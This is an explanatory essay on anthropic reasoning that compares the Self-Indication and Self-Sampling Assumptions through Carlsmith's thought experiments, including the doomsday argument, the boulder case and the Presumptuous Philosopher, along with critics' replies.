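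It doesn't give them in Carlsmith's case. Everyone wears red on heads, so anyone who sees a blue jacket knows that the coin landed tails. The people in blue drop out of the reference class, as they do in the original lit room, and your confidence in heads returns to one half. Bostrom could perhaps accept this and say that his argument about cosmology only concerns theories on which somebody makes each observation, whichever theory is true. But suppose God gives just one of the million people on heads a blue jacket. Now the people in blue can't be sure how the coin landed, so they rejoin the class, and your confidence in heads rises from one half to 99.9999%, which is too large a change for one jacket in a million.

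The escape fails in the same way in the original lit room if God adds a single person in blue on heads. People in blue can then no longer infer the result from their jackets, and someone in red is again more than 99.999% sure of heads.

Bostrom also has doubts about judging a rule by the fraction of people it makes right. It is hard to say when two people are following the same rule, and calculating that fraction requires the probabilities that the rule was supposed to supply. He therefore suggests where to divide the cases, but his division puts Carlsmith's two cases on the same side.

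### Killing people and never creating them

In a separate argument that doesn't involve changing reference classes, Carlsmith asks why those outside the class should matter at all. He adapts the argument from Stuart Armstrong's 2009 post *Avoiding doomsday* and compares two coin tosses.

In the killing case, God creates ten people in the dark whichever way a coin lands, one in a red jacket and nine in blue. After an hour he kills the nine in blue if the coin landed heads, or the one in red if tails, and then rings a bell. In the non-creation case, he creates only the person in red if the coin lands heads, and only the nine in blue if tails. In each case you are alive in the dark, and in the killing case you have heard the bell. How likely is it that your jacket is red, and so that the coin landed heads?

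SIA gives 10% in both cases, because tails leaves nine people in your situation and heads leaves one. SSA, counting each person once, also gives 10% in the killing case. You begin with a one-in-ten chance of wearing red, and surviving doesn't change it, because people in either colour have a 50% chance of dying. In the non-creation case SSA gives 50%, because everyone who exists shares your evidence whether the coin lands heads or tails.

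Carlsmith can't see why it should matter whether the missing people died an hour ago or never lived. *SIA Is Just Being a Bayesian About the Fact That One Exists* likewise objects to a "puzzling epistemic asymmetry" between creating people and failing to create them. Armstrong later changed his view for reasons to do with decision theory.

A defender of SSA can soften the contrast by counting observer-moments, as Carlsmith's own formula does. The answer in the killing case is then about 10% if the survivors die soon after the bell, about 36% if they live another ten hours, and about 48% if they live another hundred. It rises because the hour they shared with the victims becomes a smaller part of the total. This removes the sharp break between killing and non-creation, but you would need to know the survivors' life expectancy to say what colour your jacket probably is.

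Cian Dorr made a similar argument about Sleeping Beauty in 2002, as Carlsmith reports. Suppose the researchers wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands, but ring a bell an hour into Tuesday if it landed heads. During the first hour after waking, she should give each of the four combinations of day and result a probability of one quarter. If the hour passes and she hears no bell, she can rule out the combination of heads and Tuesday, which leaves heads at one third. SSA agrees if the reference class is her awakenings. But if the researchers let her sleep through Tuesday on heads, as in the original story, SSA gives heads one half.

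### Bob, Alice and Cheryl

In the 2021 version, Carlsmith traces these results to an assumption he thinks SSA makes from the start, that you would have existed in any world that contains someone with your evidence. Suppose God tosses a coin and creates one person if it lands heads and a million if it lands tails, all in white rooms. The coin lands tails. Bob reasons that he exists, that he would have existed either way, and that heads is therefore 50% likely. Alice, in the next room, reasons the same way about herself. But the heads world contains only one person, so they can't both be right that they would have existed either way. In fact, neither is right, because God would have created Cheryl if the coin had landed heads.

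Carlsmith concedes that this isn't a tight argument. Bob can say that he knows he exists, so if the coin did land heads, the one person in the heads world is Bob. He isn't making a claim about what God would have done. Alice can say the same about herself without contradicting him, because they have different evidence. Carlsmith has no strong view about how a dispute over these two senses of "if" would end, and offers the example mainly to show how SSA looks to someone who already favours SIA.

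Bob's answer has some merit, but it would prove too much. He knows that his jacket is red, so if the coin landed heads, then it landed heads and his jacket is red. Nobody concludes from this that the jacket's colour is no evidence about the coin. A defender of SSA still has to explain why existing is different from wearing red. Saying that Bob couldn't have noticed his own absence isn't enough. If God kills 99 of 100 people on heads and one on tails, the survivors couldn't have noticed their own deaths either, but each should be 99% confident of tails.

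One counterargument is that "people who might be you" is no better defined than a reference class, because it is unclear whether your evidence is shared by a brain in a vat that receives the same signals as yours, or by a computer program that simulates you. In a discussion of *In SIA, reference classes (almost) don't matter*, one commenter argues that SSA is more arbitrary than SIA only if its reference class differs from the class of all observers, since SIA also relies on a concept of an observer. Carlsmith allows that an account of evidence different from his own could change the analysis.

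SIA and SSA both inherit these problems, because both formulas require you to count the observers who share your evidence. SSA also requires you to count everyone in the reference class, and the commenter's suggestion doesn't remove that requirement. In the chimpanzee case, SIA doesn't require you to decide whether a chimpanzee is an observer, because no chimpanzee in the jungle has the evidence of a human in a white room.

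## The doomsday argument and the costs of the rival rule

The doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter first formulated, treats your early place in human history as evidence that this history will be short. Carlsmith works through a simple version with two possible futures. Based on ordinary evidence about nuclear war, pandemics and so on, there is a 10% probability that humanity will die out after about 200 billion people have lived, and a 90% probability that 200 trillion people will live.

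If the reference class is humans, SSA divides each future's prior by its total number of humans, because one person has your evidence in either future. Early extinction gets 0.1 ÷ 200 billion and long survival gets 0.9 ÷ 200 trillion. The odds are about 111 to 1 in favour of early extinction, so its probability rises from 10% to 99%. Under SIA it stays at 10%, because the number of people with your evidence is the same in both futures.

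Most versions of the argument use your birth rank, which is your position in the order of all human births. Carlsmith thinks the argument works without it, because what matters is how many members of the reference class don't share your evidence. In *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*, Bradley (2005) argues against Bradley Monton's attempt to construct such a version. You need evidence that later people would lack, such as today's date, though not your exact rank. If you had no idea when you lived, someone with your particular memories would be about a thousand times more likely to exist in the longer history, which would offset the thousandfold penalty under SSA.

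### From extinction to the boulder

In both the doomsday argument and the boulder case, you know that you are one of the early people, and a future event determines how many outsiders will follow you. Early extinction corresponds to the boulder's swerve. The main difference is the size of the shift, which is a factor of a thousand for humanity and a trillion for the boulder.

Matthew Adelstein's *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (2024) describes a case that falls between the two. A nuclear device will destroy the world only if a random number generator picks 47 from the numbers 1 to 50. Humanity faces few other threats. With Carlsmith's two population sizes, SSA raises the probability of a 47 from 2% to about 95%. The case also counters Ćirković's point about coherence gaps, because a 47 is the most likely way for the future to turn out small.

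If you refuse to expect the swerve or the 47, you need a reason to accept the doomsday argument, since all three come from the same formula. This doesn't by itself refute the doomsday argument, because someone convinced by it can reason the other way and accept the boulder result as a surprising consequence of a sound rule. They can also use Bostrom's replies on Adam's behalf.

Some people find the doomsday conclusion intuitive. If 200 trillion people will ever live, only one in a thousand is among the first 200 billion, and it seems odd that you are one of them. But this intuition doesn't favour SSA over SIA, because learning that you are early, like seeing a red jacket, is equally strong evidence under both rules. The conclusion may also seem easier to accept because nobody has a firm estimate of extinction risk, whereas we know roughly how boulders roll.

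Brewer and colleagues also keep the doomsday update. They multiply the probability that a person with your exact memories exists by the probability of selecting that person from everyone who exists, which penalises the hypothesis that N people exist by a factor of 1/N. They accept that the last survivor of a catastrophe would have some reason to think that few people had ever lived. They reply that every statistical method misleads people with unusual data, and that strong prior evidence can outweigh a "relatively modest" factor. But in the boulder case the factor is a trillion, which overwhelms a prior of a million to one. Their formula gives the same answer as SSA there, because someone with your memories exists whichever way the boulder goes.

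### Adding and removing outsiders

The size of the doomsday update depends on who is in the reference class. If the class contains all observers, and 10^18 aliens exist whether or not humanity dies out early, a few hundred trillion extra humans hardly change your share of the class, so the update is small. There is also no update from the extra people if everyone after the first 200 billion will be a brain emulation and emulations don't count, because they don't enlarge the class.

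| Reference class | Members if humanity ends early | Members if it survives | Probability of early extinction under SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All humans, including any emulations | 200 billion | 200 trillion | 99.1% |
| The same, plus 10^18 aliens | 1.0000002 × 10^18 | 1.0002 × 10^18 | 10.002% |
| Biological humans only, if all later people are emulations | 200 billion | 200 billion | 10% |

Carlsmith allows that outsiders might soften SSA's results in the real world, but he considers the appeal to them ad hoc. Outsiders also help only if you have strong independent evidence that they exist. If you started out thinking it equally likely that the 10^18 aliens exist and that humanity is alone, SSA would give you odds of about 500,000 to 1 against the aliens existing, and the probability of early extinction would return to about 99%.

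Carlsmith makes a similar complaint about excluding emulations from the reference class to escape the argument, an option Bostrom has expressed interest in. Adelstein adds that even if future people are too different to belong to your reference class, the argument still implies that there won't be many more people like you. To block it completely, you would have to exclude future people no matter how similar they are to you, which Adelstein calls "strangely parochial".

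Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of class makes no real difference as long as the class is large enough for the question. They compare *Homo sapiens* with the genus *Homo* and find that changing the class only multiplies the result by the fraction of the genus that is *sapiens*. That works if this fraction doesn't depend on how many of us there will be, but it does when the number of outsiders is fixed. In the alien example, the human fraction is a thousand times larger in the longer history, which cancels the doomsday update.

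SSA also favours solipsism, because if you are the only observer, you make up the whole reference class. Carlsmith calculates that if the alternative is a class of 100 billion, solipsism gets a boost of 100 billion to one. SSA likewise gives you reason to doubt that your memories are real and that you have a future, since a real past and a future would both add observer-moments to the class.

### How SIA leaves the odds alone

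Bostrom's version of SIA adds a premise to SSA, and that premise cancels the doomsday shift. If the prior odds of early extinction are 1 to 9 and the longer history would contain a thousand times more people, the added premise changes the odds to 1 to 9,000. Your early position then multiplies them by a thousand, which restores 1 to 9. The two adjustments cancel for any prior odds and any population ratio.

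Carlsmith thinks this description makes SIA look worse than it is, as if one extreme update happened to balance another. On his formula, someone who knows when they live "doesn't lunge at all". He is right about that person, but the description does fit someone who doesn't know when they live. SIA would make that person extremely confident in the longer history, and the two sides dispute whether that confidence is reasonable.

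Adelstein uses the cancellation to argue that no other rule can avoid the doomsday argument. Learning that you are early favours the shorter history, so unless you already favoured the longer one, you end up expecting doom. David Builes has suggested keeping the same odds after learning that you are early. Adelstein replies that anyone who learned they were late would become certain of the longer history, so on average people's confidence in it would rise. The same incoherence arises when someone in the ten-person jacket case keeps their credence at one half.

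SIA may bring a different kind of pessimism. We see no signs of other civilisations, so something must usually stop lifeless matter from becoming a civilisation that others can see. Katja Grace argued in 2010 that SIA favours an obstacle after our stage over one before it, because a later obstacle lets more civilisations reach our stage, so more people share our evidence. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) similarly argues that SIA's supporters need something that suppresses observers, because SIA favours a crowded universe, which is hard to reconcile with the silent sky. The paper proposes a destructive "infection".

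Adelstein replies that Grace's conclusion is bad news but not a reason to reject SIA, and that it doesn't lead to anything like Lazy Adam. The extra people in Grace's argument are people you might be, while Adam knows that he isn't one of his own descendants. Adelstein also doubts that the argument predicts doom, because some worlds with late obstacles contain vast simulations of early civilisations, and SIA favours those worlds even more.

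### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA is a case he calls the Presumptuous Philosopher. In Carlsmith's version, physicists have two theories left, and the evidence supports them equally. The universe contains a trillion observers on T1 and a trillion trillion on T2. The physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between the theories. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because under SIA T2 is already a trillion times more likely.

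The philosopher would also be very hard to persuade. If experiments later favoured T1 by a million to one, the odds under SIA would still be a million to one in favour of T2.

Brewer and colleagues give a more realistic example. Someone who has spent her whole life in a cell wonders how likely life is to arise on a suitable planet, and starts with a prior spread evenly over many orders of magnitude. She updates on her own existence using a rule of Radford Neal's that resembles SIA in this case. She becomes 99.9% sure that the chance of life arising on such a planet is above one in a thousand, and so almost certain that life is common in the Milky Way.

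Carlsmith agrees that the philosopher's confidence is a very bad result, but makes three qualifications:

- The extra observers matter only if you might be one of them.
- Nobody should be certain of SIA. If you give it 90% and SSA 10%, a simple average would leave T1 with about 10% once experiments favour it.
- It is somewhat unfair to imagine the philosopher losing bet after bet, because if SIA is right this will almost never happen.

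The last two qualifications are in tension. Suppose you treat SIA and SSA as competing forecasts and start out 90% confident in SIA. If an experiment then favours T1 by a thousand to one, a result about 500 times more likely under SSA than under SIA, your confidence in SIA should fall to about 2%. It isn't clear that a rule of reasoning can lose support the way a forecast does, and Carlsmith leaves open how to divide confidence between the rules. He grants that the qualifications don't remove the objection.

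His main reply is that SSA is presumptuous too. Suppose that both theories put the Earth at the centre of a finite sphere of space, and that T2's sphere is larger. Everyone elsewhere can tell that they aren't at the centre. The number of people who share your evidence is then the same on both theories, so someone who accepts SIA waits for the experiment. Someone who accepts SSA and counts all observers favours T1 at odds of a trillion to one.

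Olle Häggström's *Another presumptuous philosopher* (2022) gives a similar example. In this example, humanity knows that it is alone and has eliminated every risk of early extinction, and the two remaining theories differ only in how long the universe will last. A philosopher who accepts SSA says that the shorter-lived universe is a trillion times more likely. Neither philosopher would want to correct the physicists in the other's case. Häggström concludes that the two cases together favour neither rule, and suspects that we will have to accept some strange conclusion.

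Adelstein is more comfortable with the philosopher's reasoning and compares it to a case about eggs. There are a googolplex of eggs, one for each possible person, and either all of them hatch or only a few million do. If you hatched, you seem to have excellent evidence that they all did. This would be obvious if everyone had first spent a few seconds inside their egg thinking about their chances, and Adelstein argues that those few seconds can't make a difference.

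Under SSA, the seconds of thought inside the eggs make a difference. People who think inside their eggs are observers, so they belong to the reference class even if they never hatch. Without those seconds, people who never hatch would never exist. The argument therefore relies on the claim that dying and never existing have the same evidential weight. Carlsmith's comparison of killing with non-creation supports that claim, but a defender of SSA denies it.

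Adelstein also points out that we often believe unlikely things happened in the past because they explain what we now see, but future events can't explain evidence we already have. Under SIA, someone who knows when they live can be confident of an unlikely past event because it led to many people, but not of an unlikely future one. This asymmetry is a reason to find the boulder more troubling than the philosopher, though it doesn't make odds of a trillion to one more believable.

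### Saving the puppy under SIA

Carlsmith also looks for a version of the boulder case that works against SIA. In "Save the puppy as SIA", the puppy is in the same danger, but now a swerve creates more people. If the boulder swerves, a machine you have set up will make a trillion copies of you, memories included, each in a sealed white room. You then go into a sealed white room yourself.

Before you enter, only one observer-moment has your evidence, whatever the boulder does. The probability of a swerve therefore stays at its prior, which we can again set at one in a million. Once you are inside, about a trillion people share your evidence if the boulder swerved, and one does if it didn't. The weight for a swerve is 0.000001 × 1,000,000,000,000, or a million, and the weight for no swerve is about 1, so your odds that it swerved should be about a million to one.

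This confidence comes entirely from the possibility that you are a copy. If you found a mark on your hand that only the original has, the probability of a swerve would return to one in a million. The same would happen if someone killed all but one of the people in the rooms before opening the doors, because in either world only one person would have the survivor's evidence.

Carlsmith thinks this is less bad than the original case, mainly because nobody expects a swerve in advance. Before you enter the room, setting up the machine gives you no reason to expect the puppy to live, so you have little reason to pay for the machine. He compares a person who is wrong inside the room to the number 672, drawn from a bucket of a thousand numbers. If 672 could reason, it would be reasoning well to conclude that there were probably many draws, and if there were few, it would just have been unlucky.

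Nearly everyone in a white room who concludes that the boulder swerved is right, which supports Carlsmith. Across a million separate universes, the boulder hits the puppy in 999,999, and the one person in a white room in each of them is wrong. It swerves in the remaining universe, where about a trillion people are right. A defender of SSA can object that counting people favours SIA from the start, and that the reasoning fails in almost every universe. But the original boulder case has only one forecaster in each universe, so SSA does badly whether we count people or universes.

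Carlsmith still faces a problem, because before you enter the room, you can predict that you will soon be almost certain of something you now give odds of a million to one against. A mismatch between present and expected future confidence counted against Bostrom's changing reference classes, so Carlsmith can't simply dismiss it here. He can answer that you lose track of who you are when you enter the room, whereas nobody becomes less sure of who they are when the lights come on. You could try to correct your future confidence by leaving yourself a note saying that the puppy is almost certainly dead. The note would help the original, but if the boulder did swerve, it would also mislead a trillion copies.

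### Vast and infinite populations

The Presumptuous Philosopher chooses between respectable theories, but under SIA even a ridiculous theory can end up more probable than its rivals if it contains enough people. Carlsmith imagines hidden realms containing Graham's number of people with exactly your experience, a number far too large to write out in ordinary notation. You might give this idea a tiny prior, but it is easy to add people faster than the prior falls.

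He compares this to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger promises such an enormous reward that even a tiny chance he is honest seems to justify handing over your wallet. He thinks SIA shares this problem with a respectable theory, expected utility theory, which people still use despite it. SSA is safer here because the fraction n/r cannot exceed one, however many people a hypothesis adds.

Infinite populations are a worse problem for SIA. Carlsmith thinks the best version of the rule makes you certain that infinitely many people share your evidence, but then gives you no way to compare the infinite worlds you might be in. Suppose God flips a coin and creates an infinite line of people either way. On heads, one in every million wears a red jacket and the rest wear blue, while on tails everyone wears red. Seeing that your jacket is red should make tails much more likely, but SIA multiplies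 both priors by infinity, so it can't favor tails.

SSA also has to divide infinity by infinity when the reference class is infinite. A defender could instead use the fraction of people in red within an ever larger sphere, and SIA could use the number of such people per unit of space. Both repairs make your beliefs depend on how people are arranged. SSA also leads to the opposite certainty from SIA, because it rules out an infinite reference class once you have narrowed down your position to a finite number of people.

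Adelstein accepts that SIA strongly supports the existence of every possible person, and cites independent views on which they might all exist, including David Lewis's theory that every possible world is real. But this undercuts SIA's simple answer to the doomsday argument, because the 10% figure depends on comparing two finite numbers of people who share your evidence. If both numbers are infinite, the formula gives no answer without one of the repairs.

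### Doing without either rule

Stuart Armstrong, who had defended SIA in 2009, moved on to a theory of decisions. He asks which policy you would have committed to beforehand, instead of what you should believe once you wake up. Sleeping Beauty's case shows why someone might want this. Suppose that on each waking she can accept a bet that pays $20 if the coin landed heads and costs her $10 if it landed tails. On Sunday, a policy of accepting breaks even, because she would lose twice on tails. When she wakes, under SIA her probability of heads is one third. If she also reasons that her other self will choose as she does, she expects to lose $20 in total on tails, which has a probability of two thirds, so she refuses unless heads pays $40.

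Committing to a policy on Sunday removes this conflict. Carlsmith finds the approach interesting, but replies that it doesn't settle what to believe, since someone watching the boulder can still ask whether it will swerve. He adds that SSA produces the same conflict in some versions of the story. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* questions people's confidence that evidential decision theory and anthropic updating don't work together.

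Other critics doubt that either rule has a sound basis. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that reason never compels us to assign particular probabilities to purely self-locating beliefs, and that dividing probability equally among the people you might be is not an a priori principle of rationality. This would threaten both SIA and SSA, which rely on equal division, and would undermine Adelstein's argument, which requires you to assign a probability to being early before you know when you live. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, objects that the same pattern of inference applies to any set of things subject to uncertain selection, and that treating it as special to observers bypasses established methods of probability.

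The forum post *Not Even Evidence* makes a more specific objection, using a case in which a million identical copies of you live too far apart for any signal to pass between them. Either none of them will see a pink message on their screen, or all but one will. If you see no message, SSA favours the first possibility by a million to one, and the post objects that your brain can't carry information about such distant events. A commenter replies that if you and a distant copy set out with identical letters, you can learn what is in the other's by opening yours, without any signal. SIA favours the first possibility by the same ratio, because the number of copies is the same in both cases. Anyone who rejects this inference has to explain why seeing a red jacket is evidence when God creates ten people either way.

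A commenter on *SIA Is Just Being a Bayesian About the Fact That One Exists* complains that SIA's supporters defend it by pointing to the faults of SSA, when both rules could be wrong. He is right that SSA's faults don't prove SIA, and *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) still describes SIA as controversial. The commenter suggests reasoning instead from the process that actually created you. But this doesn't settle the dark room case, where people who know the whole process, a coin toss followed by the creation of one person or many, still disagree about the answer.

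Carlsmith is open to a better theory but doubts that it could avoid the philosopher's conclusion. If Beauty should give heads a probability of one third when tails means two awakenings, it is hard to see why the same reasoning should not apply when tails means a trillion. A theory could give less weight to each additional awakening, but he finds that implausible too.
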